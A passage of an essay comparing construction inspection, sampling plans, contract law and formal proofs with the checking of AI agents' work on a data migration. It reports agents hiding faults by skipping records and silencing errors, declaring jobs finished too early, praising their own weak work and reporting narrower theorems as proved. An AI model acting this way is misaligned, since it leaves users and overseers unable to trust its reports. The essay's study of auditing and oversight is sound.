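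Cooper learned of the mistake from a report on materials dated 1 February 1906. By then the workshop had made all the steel for that arm, and much of it was in place. Cooper estimated that the extra weight raised the stresses by 7 to 10 per cent. He thought this was still safe and let the work go on. The Commission concluded that the error would have condemned the bridge even if the chords had been strong enough. Correcting it in 1905 would have taken some calculation and new drawings, but a year later it would have meant scrapping a large part of the bridge.

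#### The last days

The first warning signs at the bridge were reports of bending, which ENR's *Construction History* dates to June 1907. More of the chords bent in August, and some workers were so worried that they stayed away for a few days. According to Engineers Ireland, one member went from 19 to 57 millimetres out of line in two weeks. Cooper and the builder first thought it had been bent before it was installed, or that something had hit it. Norman McLure, Cooper's inspector on the site, disagreed because he could find no marks from a blow.

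ENR reports that a construction foreman at Quebec stopped the work on 27 August and then changed his mind, so it isn't quite right to say, as people often do, that nobody there felt able to stop it. Edward Hoare, chief engineer of the company that had commissioned the bridge, supported the restart. He told Cooper that "the moral effect of holding up the work would be very bad" and that they might lose their men for the season.

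McLure went to New York to see Cooper. On the 29th Cooper sent a telegram: "Place no more load on Quebec bridge until all facts considered." But he sent it to the builder's office in Pennsylvania and assumed that work on the site had already stopped. The builder's chief engineer read the telegram and ignored it, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Québec Bridge Disaster*. The bridge fell that evening.

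The Commission thought nothing could have saved the bridge after 27 August, though better judgement might have saved the people on it. It criticised Hoare's company for choosing a chief engineer without experience of large bridges, and the builder for having no engineer there who was fit to take complete control of the site. The builder's resident engineer, A. H. Birks, had fairly little experience. The Commission found that he faithfully carried out his duties, which were to see that each piece of steel went in the right place and that the crew followed the written instructions. Birks had complete confidence in the designers, and he died in the collapse.

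Like an inspector at the Hyatt Regency, Birks could have compared every part with its drawing and found nothing wrong. But the bending was evidence from the structure itself. The people on site measured it accurately, but the man they relied on to interpret it was a day's journey away, and his order to stop had to go through a company that wanted to finish the work.

### Seventeen schools in Edinburgh

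In January 2016, a storm blew down the outer brick wall at one end of Oxgangs Primary School in Edinburgh. About nine tonnes of masonry fell. No child was hurt. John Cole, the architect who led the inquiry, called this "a matter of timing and luck". The city closed 17 schools, affecting around 7,600 pupils, according to the trade magazine Construction Management.

The wall was a cavity wall, made of two thin walls with a gap between them. Metal strips called wall ties cross the gap, with each end set in the mortar, so that the two walls resist the wind together. The Scottish Government's *Building standards compliance and enforcement review* gives incorrectly installed wall ties as the principal cause of the collapse. Cole's inquiry found that many ties didn't reach the required 50 millimetres into the mortar, especially in the outer wall.

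If the gap between the walls is slightly too wide, the ties may not reach far enough into the outer wall. Suppose the ties are 225 millimetres long and the gap should be 100, which leaves about 62 millimetres of tie for each wall. If the builder puts up the inner wall first, sets 65 millimetres of each tie in it, and then builds the outer wall 30 millimetres too far away, only 30 millimetres of the tie will reach into the outer wall. The bricklayer can see this until the next row of bricks goes on, perhaps a few minutes later. After that, the wall looks the same as a good one. A metal detector can find the ties but can't show how far they go into the mortar, so an inspector has to take out bricks to check.

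Cole blamed the bricklaying, its supervision and the builder's quality checks. The council and the private partnership that provided its schools had both relied heavily on the builder to check its own work. Most of the people who might have noticed the short ties therefore worked for the firm that would have had to pay to rebuild the wall. Local authorities then found similar defects in a significant number of other recently built Scottish schools.

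A clerk of works who visited unannounced a few times a week wouldn't have seen every tie either, but would have had a good chance of finding a fault this common, and the bricklayers would have known that.

### What agents cover up

An agent can also bury its early work under later work. It may assume in the first hour that every amount is in cents, then build everything else on that assumption. It may find 300 records it can't read and make its program skip them, which also stops the error messages. Or it may work around a fault instead of fixing it. Suppose its program swaps the day and the month on some invoices, and the agent notices that a list of overdue bills looks wrong. If it corrects the list instead of the dates, the invoices will still be wrong, and anyone who fixes the dates later will break the list.

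An application can look finished and still have faults like this. An engineer at Anthropic examined the game program whose characters ignored the controls and found that the cause was a broken connection deep in the code, which nothing on the screen helped to locate.

With software, unlike brickwork, the harness can save every version of the files, so a user can go back to an earlier one if they know which to open. What the agent wrote while working is less useful, because a model's visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable record of its work. Inspectors should look at the files and the data, preferably before anything else depends on them.

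### Starting with every feature marked as failing

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes a way of working that makes an agent inspect its work as it goes. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so a long job may run as a series of sessions, each starting with no memory of the last. Anthropic compares this to engineers working in shifts who never speak to one another.

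Left to itself, the company's model Claude tended to attempt a whole application at once. It would run out of context partway through and leave a feature half-built, with no notes, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, it would start a new session, see how much already worked, and declare the job done.

Anthropic's remedy starts with a special session. In a trial project to copy the claude.ai website, the agent used this session to list more than 200 features, with steps for testing each one, and marked them all as failing. In later sessions, the agent could change only the marks, under instructions that deleting or rewriting a test was unacceptable. A forgotten feature therefore stays on the list as failing, whereas a list of finished work would omit it and somebody would have to notice the omission.

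In each later session, the agent first reads the notes and the history of changes. It then starts the application and runs a basic test, which for the website meant opening a chat, sending a message and getting a reply. It chooses one failing feature to build only after running this test. It tests the feature in a browser as a person would, saves the new version with a description, and updates the notes.

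The test at the start of a session does more than any other step to keep faults from being covered up. If the last session broke something, the agent finds out before building on the fault. Anthropic warned that an agent that started a new feature without testing first would probably make the damage worse.

Anthropic developed this method on web applications and published no success rates for it. The tests also missed anything the agent couldn't see. For example, Claude couldn't see one kind of browser pop-up, and features that used it tended to have more bugs.

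Listing hundreds of features at the start could also force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions, as Prabaker and Wilson (2026), two Anthropic employees, explain in their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot*. With Opus 4.6, they let the agent build for two hours without handing it one feature at a time. The engineer who tried a planner, a generator and an evaluator likewise moved the evaluation to the end when that model arrived. Dropping intermediate checks is sensible if the model makes few mistakes and the final check can still find them. A better model doesn't help with the second condition, because the final check can't examine evidence that a later stage has destroyed.

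The method's main weakness is that the agent that builds a feature also marks it as passing, much as the builders of Edinburgh's schools checked their own work. Anthropic later reported that agents asked to judge their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when a person can see that it is mediocre.

### A separate auditor each round

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, took the marking away from the builder. Their system splits a job into rounds and gives each round to three agents:

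- The manager keeps a record of the job, in which every requirement counts as pending until there is evidence for it. It chooses the next piece of work and writes down what would count as finished. It can't see or touch the computer where the work happens.
- The executor does that piece of work, in up to half an hour, and reports what it did. It starts each round afresh, without the history of earlier rounds.
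- The auditor gets up to five minutes to inspect the result. It can read files and run tests but may not change anything. It sees the executor's report but not its reasoning, and it has to base its findings on the files, programs and screens themselves.

The manager marks a requirement completed only when the auditor's findings support it. If the auditor alters the work while inspecting it, the harness detects this and the audit doesn't count. The job ends after at most 25 rounds.

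The cleanest test used WeaveBench, a set of 114 computer tasks that need both typed commands and work on screen. The same model, Qwen 3.7-Plus, passed 51.8 per cent of the tasks in the ordinary Claude Code harness and 80.7 per cent with the three agents. On a set of command-line tasks, the pass rate rose from 69.7 to 77.2 per cent.

Ma and colleagues also report that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 12 of 34 long office tasks (35.3 per cent) under the new system, up from 7 (20.6 per cent) as a single agent. This increase is weak evidence for auditing, because the new system could type commands while the single agent could only use the screen, one action at a time. Two tasks that the single agent had completed perfectly scored zero under the new system.

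Even the WeaveBench result doesn't show how much the auditor contributed. The system also divides the work, restarts the executor each round and replans after every audit, and Ma and colleagues didn't test these separately. They describe runs in which the order of inspection clearly mattered. One task was to repair a spreadsheet formula and keep pictures of the errors before and after. The single agent fixed the spreadsheet before it had taken all the "before" pictures, when it was too late to take the rest, and scored 0.45 out of 1. In the system with the auditor, the manager's record still listed those pictures as pending, so the executor took them first, and the system scored 0.87.

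The extra inspection didn't always increase token use. The system used 2.3 times as many tokens on WeaveBench but 24 per cent fewer on the command-line tasks, and the auditor accounted for between 19 and 38 per cent of the total. On 17 WeaveBench games, Opus 4.7 scored higher with the system and used about a third fewer tokens, probably because it needed fewer repairs. The weaker Qwen model used more than three times as many.

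An auditor can also be confidently wrong. Ma and colleagues found that if the manager misread the task, the auditor could verify the wrong answer, and scores on data-science tasks fell from 79 to 67 per cent. All three agents normally ran on the same model, which makes a shared misreading more likely. In the invoice job, an auditor that had only the mapping would confirm that the agent had divided every lira amount by 100, as instructed.

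### Two hold points for the invoices

An auditing agent could check the invoice job every hour without disturbing anyone. The user, however, should set only a few hold points, at the stages that destroy evidence, because the agent doing the job may have to wait at each one.

One inspection is on the first morning, when the agent has copied the old database but hasn't converted anything. All the later tests compare the new database with this copy. If the old program keeps its oldest invoices in a separate file and the copy leaves them out, every test will pass. An inspector can still find the gap that morning by checking the copy against the old program's count of invoices and the amount each customer owes. But the accounts department keeps recording payments in the old program while the agent works, and the agent will have to add those at the end. By the fourth day the old program's balances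 will have changed, and nobody could easily tell whether a difference came from a bad copy or from three days of ordinary business.

The user should therefore print the old program's totals when the data is copied and compare them with the copy before releasing the agent. While the old program is open, the user can also look up an invoice in lire. If the screen shows 500,000 and the copy contains 500000, the old program stored lire as whole numbers, and the mapping is wrong. Both checks together might take half an hour. The equivalent check at Quebec was calculating the bridge's weight on paper in early 1905.

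The other hold point comes before the agent loads the payments. Suppose the new program archives an invoice as soon as a payment covers it, and keeps the total but not the lines. Of the 240,000 invoices, 228,000 are paid, so loading the payments would remove the lines from 95 per cent of them. Nobody could then use the new program to check whether the lines of a paid invoice in marks had added up to its total. The checks on individual lines therefore have to run on every invoice before the agent loads the payments, and the user should look at the results and open a few of the stranger invoices.

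While the agent waits for the user, it can write the program that loads the payments and try it on a copy.

The harness should block the agent from writing any payments until the user has released them, because after two days an agent may lose track of an instruction to wait. That way, stopping the work doesn't depend on a message reaching the right office. The release should also record which version of the mapping the user checked, because it doesn't cover invoices that the agent converts again under a later version.

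## Checking everything by machine or a sample by hand

After the last hold point, the user in the invoice example has 240,000 finished invoices and eight hours to check them. At a minute each, the user can check 480, or one in 500. In the 1920s, engineers at Bell, the American telephone company, worked out how much a buyer can learn from a sample that small.

### Dodge and Romig's sampling plans

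Bell received telephone parts in large batches. Inspecting every part by hand was expensive, and inspectors checking thousands of identical parts get careless, so even a full inspection lets some bad ones through. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed a cheaper method called acceptance sampling, in which the buyer accepts or rejects a whole batch based on a random sample. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), they used probability theory to protect the buyer from bad batches at the lowest inspection cost.

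A plan consists of a sample size, n, and an acceptance number, c. The inspector draws n items at random and accepts the batch if no more than c of them are defective. Suppose n is 50 and c is 1, and a share p of the batch is defective. The inspector accepts the batch if the sample has no defects or exactly one, so the probability of acceptance is

(1 − p)⁵⁰ + 50p(1 − p)⁴⁹.

If 1 per cent of the batch is defective, this comes to 0.605 + 0.306, or about 91 per cent. If 5 per cent is defective, it is 0.077 + 0.202, or about 28 per cent.

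The formula doesn't include the size of the batch. As long as the batch is much larger than the sample, 50 items from 240,000 are as informative as 50 from 5,000, because each draw has the same chance of finding a defect.

The American Society for Quality traces the terms "producer's risk" and "consumer's risk" to Dodge and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories. If the buyer and the producer agree that a batch with 1 per cent defective items is good and one with 5 per cent is bad, the producer's risk is the chance that the buyer rejects a good batch, and the consumer's risk is the chance that they accept a bad one.

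| Plan | Good batch refused | Bad batch accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50 drawn, no defects allowed | 39% | 8% |
| 50 drawn, one allowed | 9% | 28% |
| 100 drawn, two allowed | 8% | 12% |

A buyer who allows no defects mostly shifts the risk to the seller. Reducing the risk for both sides requires inspecting more items.

Dodge and Romig's *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941) contains four sets of tables that let inspectors look up a plan instead of calculating one. In double sampling, the inspector draws a small sample and takes a second only if the first is neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Some of Bell's plans also required inspectors to check every part in a rejected batch and replace the bad ones. If the plan is to draw 50 parts and allow one defective, this keeps the average share of defective parts after inspection below about 1.7 per cent, however bad the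 incoming batches are. Very bad batches do little harm because the inspector rejects nearly all of them. The share is highest when about 3 per cent of a supplier's parts are defective, and its batches then pass roughly half the time.

### Tighter inspection after bad batches

The method spread during the Second World War because the armed forces had to check enormous quantities of supplies. Bell staff helped develop the wartime plans, which grew into Military Standard 105D, according to *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982). NIST, the American measurement institute, explains that buyer and seller first agree on an "acceptable quality level" for a product. The standard then provides normal, tightened and reduced plans, with rules for switching between them.

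SQC Online's chart *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)* gives the rules from a later edition. The buyer moves to tightened inspection after two rejections in five consecutive batches, and returns to normal inspection after five acceptances in a row. After ten acceptances in a row, the buyer can move to reduced inspection, but a single rejection there restores normal inspection. If five batches in a row remain on tightened inspection, the buyer stops accepting batches by sample.

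These rules make up for the weakness of a small sample. If 5 per cent of the items in a supplier's batches are defective, 28 per cent of the batches will pass under the plan above, but there is a 98 per cent chance that at least two of the first five will be rejected. If 1 per cent of the items are defective, that chance is about 7 per cent.

The Defense Department cancelled the standard in February 1995, eight months after William Perry's order to cut back on military specifications. EverySpec's *MIL-STD-105E (Notice 1)* (1995) refers buyers to a civilian standard instead. A later military standard, *MIL-STD-1916*, sensibly added that before tightened inspection ends, the supplier must correct the cause of the defects as well as deliver five good batches.

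### Three hundred invoices

Suppose the user checks 300 invoices drawn at random from the 240,000, which takes five hours, and finds no errors. If 1 per cent of all the invoices were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no errors slightly less than 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The user can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. But that still leaves room for up to about 2,400 wrong invoices. To lower the limit to 0.1 per cent, the user would have to check about 3,000 invoices and find no errors, which would take more than six working days.

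The errors may also be concentrated in one small group. Suppose 1,200 of the invoices (0.5 per cent) are in lire, and the agent made all their amounts a hundred times too small because nobody caught the mistake at the first hold point. A random sample of 300 will contain 1.5 lire invoices on average, but about 22 per cent of the time (0.995³⁰⁰) it will contain none.

The user can avoid this by sampling each currency separately:

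| Currency | Invoices | Checked by hand | Limit on the error rate if all are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 230,000 | 200 | 1.5% |
| Marks | 8,800 | 70 | 4.2% |
| Lire | 1,200 | 30 | 9.5% |

This takes the same five hours. The limit for dollars is somewhat looser, but the user is now certain to find a mistake that affects every lire invoice, and has a 96 per cent chance of finding one that affects a tenth of them. The user has to think of the groups beforehand. Currency is an obvious choice, and the accounts department might suggest others, such as credit notes or customers with two accounts.

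### What the arithmetic assumes

Dodge and Romig's calculations assume that the inspector draws the sample at random. A user who opens the first 300 invoices on the list will see only the oldest, and one who asks the agent for 300 examples will see whatever the agent chooses. After the agent has finished, a separate program should pick invoice numbers at random from the old database, so that the sample can include lost invoices.

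Sampling also works best when the items are alike and their defects have separate causes. In a factory, a worn tool might spoil one screw in fifty. An agent's program usually treats every invoice of the same kind in the same way, so one misreading can spoil all 1,200 invoices in lire and leave the rest untouched. The 1 per cent limit still holds, because the user drew the sample at random from the whole list, but the average error rate may not match the rate in any particular group.

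When errors repeat, finding one can also help the user find the others. A factory plan may accept one defect in 50, but one wrong invoice suggests a rule that has probably made other invoices wrong. The user should therefore find the cause, have the agent correct every invoice it affects, and then draw a new sample. Simply rerunning the job until a sample is clean is dangerous. If 1 per cent of the invoices are wrong every time, a user who draws a fresh 300 after each run has about a 40 per cent chance of getting a clean sample within ten tries. The condition in *MIL-STD-1916* about correcting the cause guards against this.

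A program's lines can't be sampled like screws from a batch. Most lines are neither right nor wrong by themselves, and a single bad one can ruin everything the others do. A reviewer who reads 300 lines out of 100,000 and finds them correct has learned very little about whether the program works. It makes more sense to sample what the program does by running it on inputs drawn at random from those it will receive in use. The result applies only to that kind of use, and not to an attacker who looks for the one input in a million that fails.

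The last assumption is that inspectors recognise every defect they see. If the user overlooks half the errors in the invoices they check, a clean sample of 300 rules out only an error rate above 2 per cent, or 4,800 invoices. Some errors are nearly invisible, such as an invoice with the right amount and date that has ended up in the father's account instead of the son's. Programs have similar faults, called logic bugs, where the software runs smoothly but breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that automated tools mostly miss these bugs because nothing crashes. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best.

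### Reviewers are running out of time

Programmers have traditionally had a colleague read every change before it goes into the program. AI has made this much harder to keep up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of changes each engineer completed. By April 2026, about 90 per cent of the changes carried the company's label for AI-written work.

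The company reached its goal in the tenth month. By then, the total number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to read.

| Share of changes with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

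The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading, but it seems unlikely that all of them did.

This did not obviously hurt the company. The share of changes later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that the reversal rate misses many defects and doesn't measure how hard the code will be to maintain. The evidence also comes from just one company, with unusually large AI budgets.

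*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a less clear pattern in public AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that showed no detectable AI use. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. Among "fleet operators", who presumably run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30 per cent.

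The second large study of programmers' output, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), examined how much of the extra code reached users. It compared more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Those who used every kind of tool, including autonomous agents, saved 180 per cent more changes to their code. But they worked on only 50 per cent more projects and put out 30 per cent more releases, the finished versions that people can install.

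Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the later stages, where people still have to review and release the work. In their model, each stage combines what arrives from the stage before, X, with human effort, H. They estimate that the "elasticity of substitution" between the two is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If X and H both start at 1 and count equally (a simplification), the output of a stage is

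Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling X while H stays the same raises Y by 21 per cent, and even an unlimited supply of X raises it by only 26 per cent.

Part of the difference may be harmless, since a developer can put more changes into each release. Demirer and colleagues also found that four large marketplaces had more new apps than before, but total use of new apps had not risen. They can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet.

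Both studies suggest that many teams can no longer realistically read every change. Reviewers who approve everything after a glance can miss faults, as a tired inspector does when checking a tray of screws. A team could instead carefully read a random tenth of its ordinary changes, along with every change to the parts where a fault would be serious. The random sample would at least let it estimate how many faults are in the ordinary changes it didn't read.

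### Proofs for 123 software libraries

A machine doesn't get tired, so it can check every item for any fault that a program can recognise. Checking all 240,000 invoices this way is straightforward. But a program that reads files has too many possible inputs to test them all. A 20-byte file can have about 10⁴⁸ different contents.

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input at once. Suppose a program copies a file, one byte at a time, into a space that holds 100 bytes. It keeps a counter that starts at 0, writes a byte only if the counter is below 100, and then adds 1. It therefore can't write past the end of the space, however long the file is. Writing past the end is a common cause of crashes and break-ins, and the proof rules it out without testing any files.

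Formally verifying a real program takes an argument of many thousands of steps, which used to take experts years to write. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had written such arguments for 123 widely used open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

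Each of these libraries already had "fuzz tests", which feed it large amounts of random data to find crashes. Fuzzing therefore checks only a sample of the possible inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the project turned 239 of these tests into proofs that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the program finishes without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of the test's own checks.

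*Pre-QED* (2026), which describes what is apparently the same project under the name OSS-Verify, explains that nobody wrote a separate specification, so the fuzz test itself defines correct behaviour. Some of these tests are demanding and require, for example, that a file be unchanged after the library compresses and decompresses it. If a test checks only for crashes, a library could return nonsense and still satisfy the proof.

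A typical proof is about 600,000 lines long, but people hardly need to read any of it, because a small program checks every step. They do need to read the fuzz test and the exact statement of the theorem, and to trust the mathematical description of the computer, here a RISC-V processor running Linux programs that do one thing at a time. *Pre-QED* questions whether fuzz tests, which were written for another purpose, are a good basis for proofs at all.

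Faults can also be in software that the proof doesn't cover. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a proved version of zlib, a common compression library. The test found a memory error in the supporting software that runs every program written in Lean, the language of the proof.

### Seventeen million lines about prime numbers

The largest test of machine checking so far came from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and someone reading a line every second, eight hours a day, would need 590 days to read it.

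The mathematicians and programmers who maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked:

1. The statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, and experts had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people tried it and got the same result.
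3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the two.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different languages, went through every step.

Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of these programs took less than 28 minutes. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

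Using several checkers was a reasonable precaution. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) explains that AI agents are very good at finding weaknesses in software, including the part of Lean that checks proofs, which needed fixes in August. Lean now comes with four more checkers. Under close human supervision, Claude wrote one of them and a proof that it can't accept a contradiction. A fault in the software that runs this checker could still make it give wrong results, so Lean's developers translated the checker into a second programming language, where the same fault is very unlikely to occur.

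After all this, a mistake in the reasoning is hardly possible. Engineers are rarely that certain about anything they inspect, and no sample, however large, could make them so.

### Was it the right statement?

Only the first of the four checks needed human judgement. A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but it can't check whether the statement matches what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean for all natural numbers and forget that Lean counts 0 as one of them. The statement looks right and compiles, but it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

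Xena argues that a successful proof can be evidence that a complicated statement is right, because a misstated theorem would probably be false and nobody could prove it. The company Axiom has a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Apparently nobody has checked all of those lines, but an error in one of the definitions would probably have made the proof fail, exposing the mistake.

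This argument doesn't help when the statement is true but weaker than the one people wanted. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical papers in October 2026, and Xena reports that for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. In one of these papers, on a problem open since 1960, the code proves only a corollary. A reader who saw that the proof had passed Lean's checks could easily have assumed that Lean had checked the main result.

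Agents can make this mistake in their own reports. In *KAPPA*, Wang (2026) built a system of agents that translates the proofs in statistics papers into Lean. A separate agent compares each Lean statement with the paper before anyone tries to prove it, and the system later checks that the statement hasn't changed. In all three published papers Wang tried, the system found the error that a later correction had identified. Without these precautions, the same model working directly with Lean reported some results as proved when it had proved only a narrower version.

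Experts could agree on a short statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had studied for more than a century. Few jobs for an agent come with such a statement. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, makes a related point about TLA+, a language for checking the designs of complex systems: "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". A team could probably prove that a billing program never sends the same invoice twice, but it would have much more trouble stating formally that the invoices should be easy for customers to understand.

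The user in the invoice example doesn't need a proof, because the conversion program has to work only once, on a known list. Comparing every record is just as thorough and takes much less work. A proof would be more useful for the new billing program, which has to handle invoices that nobody has written yet.

But the comparison has the same limit as a proof. If it takes its rules from the mapping, it will pass all 240,000 invoices, including the 1,200 in lire that are wrong, just as an auditing agent with only the mapping would. The user can find the error by comparing the 30 lire invoices in the hand sample with what the customers received, rather than with the mapping. The program should therefore do every check the user can write down, and the user should spend the five hours comparing invoices with evidence produced independently of the agent and its instructions.

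## Certifying the result and answering for defects

By the end of the user's one working day, programs have compared all 240,000 invoices with the old database, and the user has checked 300 by hand. Someone still has to decide whether these checks are enough for the company to start billing.

Under building contracts, an architect or engineer makes this decision by issuing a certificate, a formal statement that all or a certain amount of the work meets the contract. The client then usually has to pay, so the contract must also specify who may sign it.

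### Payment, retention and the defects period

On a large job, the builder usually applies for payment every month. The architect visits, estimates how much work the builder has done properly, and certifies a sum. The client pays it but holds back a small share, often between 3 and 10 per cent, known in Britain as the retention. The temple commissioners at Lebadeia held back a tenth. At 5 per cent, the client of a £1 million building is holding £50,000 by the end of the work.

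When the building is ready to use apart from small faults, the architect certifies "practical completion", or "substantial completion" in the United States, and the client moves in. Under common British terms, the client then releases half of the retention, and a defects period of six or twelve months begins. The builder must repair faults that appear in that time, because a roof that looked sound in July may leak in November. After the repairs, the architect issues a final certificate and the client pays the remaining £25,000 of the retention.

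The retention gives the builder a reason to return and fix defects. If he doesn't, the client can use the money to hire someone else. It doesn't help much if the builder goes bankrupt halfway through, because finishing the building will cost far more than the 5 per cent retained. Since 1935, American law has therefore required contractors on some federal projects to provide a bond, under which a guarantor is responsible for the job if the contractor abandons it.

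### A certifier whom the client pays

The builder doesn't sign the certificates, because he would be ordering his own payment. Even an honest builder is a poor judge of his own work, because if he misread a drawing while building, he will probably misread it again while checking. At the Edinburgh schools, most of the people who might have noticed the short wall ties worked for the builder.

The architect isn't neutral either, because the client pays him and may hire him again. He may also have designed the failing part, in which case a full account of the fault would embarrass him.

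English courts have tried to keep architects fair. In *Hickman v Roberts* (1913), an architect had delayed certificates because his clients told him to. The House of Lords, then the highest court, wouldn't let the clients use the missing certificates to avoid paying. In *Sutcliffe v Thackrah* (1974), architects had certified payments for bad work, and the builder then became insolvent. The same court held that the owner could sue the architects for negligence.

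These rulings can't remove an architect's interest in pleasing the client. But unlike the builder's interest in quick certification, that interest mostly makes the architect slow to certify and so more likely to find defects, except those in his own design. Building law has a separate rule for deciding who answers for design defects.

### Spearin's sewer

The US government hired a contractor named Spearin to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard for $757,800. A brick sewer crossed the site, so the government required him to move a section of it and specified the new position, dimensions and materials in its plans. He followed the plans exactly, and the government accepted the new section.

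About a year later, heavy rain at high tide burst the sewer and flooded the excavation. A dam in a connecting sewer, outside Spearin's part of the yard, had diverted most of the water into the sewer he had moved. The dam wasn't on any of the plans, and neither side had known about it. Government officials knew that the sewers sometimes overflowed, but nobody had told Spearin.

Restoring the sewer would have cost an estimated $3,875. Spearin refused to continue unless the government took responsibility for the damage and either made the sewers safe or accepted the risk of another flood. After 15 months of investigation and letters, the government cancelled his contract. In *United States v. Spearin* (1918), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a judgment of $141,180.86 in his favour, which covered his unpaid spending and the $60,000 profit he would have made.

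The Court ruled that a builder who must follow the owner's plans is not responsible for the consequences of defects in them. By prescribing the sewer in detail, the government had implicitly promised that a sewer built that way would be adequate. The contract required Spearin to examine the site, check the plans and take responsibility for the work until the government accepted it, but the Court held that these duties did not shift the risk to him. His duty to check the plans didn't oblige him to judge whether the design would work.

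The rule has limits. A builder who agrees to do something possible for a fixed sum can't claim more money because the work proves harder than expected. The Court added that Spearin might have borne the risk of inadequate existing sewers if the contract hadn't covered the sewer at all. The rule also doesn't excuse bad workmanship. Venable's *Contractors' Construction Warranties* explains that contractors make their own express or implied promises about the quality and completion of their work.

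### When the contract gives only the result

Under a performance specification, the builder chooses the method and takes the risk. According to the National Academies' *Strategies for Implementing Performance Specifications*, the builder has to achieve the result whatever it costs, and courts rarely accept the argument that it was impossible. One company promised that its equipment would keep a coal-fired power station's smoke within 20 per cent opacity. The equipment could not do this continuously, and the company argued that nobody could have, but the court held it to its promise.

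Many contracts specify both a method and a result. If the method prevents the builder from achieving the result, the owner usually pays, even if the contract contains a disclaimer. The US Army once specified three lifting points for the doors of an aircraft hangar, with a note that the contractor must verify the details before bidding. The three points didn't work, and the board that heard the dispute held the Army responsible.

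A builder who talks the owner into a different design takes on the risk of that design. On an Alaskan island known for its high winds, a contractor got the US Air Force to approve a change to a roof. The roof failed soon after he installed it, and he had to pay for the repairs.

Naming a product can also transfer the risk to whoever names it. ASCE's *A new twist* (2021) describes a contractor, Tishman, that required its subcontractor to install a particular window system. The court found that Tishman had implicitly promised that the system would perform as specified, although Tishman argued that it had written a performance specification because the contract also limited heat loss. It isn't always obvious which kind of contract the parties have made. The New York Appellate Digest reports a dispute over an underground seal in which the judges decided that this question needed a trial.

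If the agent moving the invoices were a contractor, these rules would divide its possible mistakes roughly as follows.

| Mistake | Instruction | Who would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lire invoices are a hundred times too small | Divide every amount by 100 | The user |
| The father's and son's accounts are merged | Keep every old account separate | The agent |
| A euro total is two cents out | Come within half a cent of the official conversion, by any method | The agent |
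| The new program's currency converter rounds wrongly | Use that converter | The user |
| Combined payments settle the wrong invoices | The agent proposed this and the user approved it | The agent |

For the lire invoices, the user had also required correct euro totals. The agent couldn't both follow the mapping and produce correct totals, so the user made the same mistake as the Army did with the hangar doors.

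A court can't make an agent pay, but the table still shows what needs correcting. Running the job again with a better agent would reproduce the error in the lire invoices, because the fault is in the mapping. But the user should expect more from an agent than the Supreme Court expected of Spearin. It would have been a lot to ask a bidder for a dry dock to investigate the history of Brooklyn's sewers, whereas an agent can search the old database for suspicious amounts in minutes. In the instructions, the user should ask the agent to report any doubt about whether they will work.

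### Agents that say they have finished

When a builder announces that he has finished, the architect comes to the site, but nobody treats the announcement as proof. The user of an AI agent often gets only the announcement. *Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, September 2026) measured how reliable agents' announcements are.

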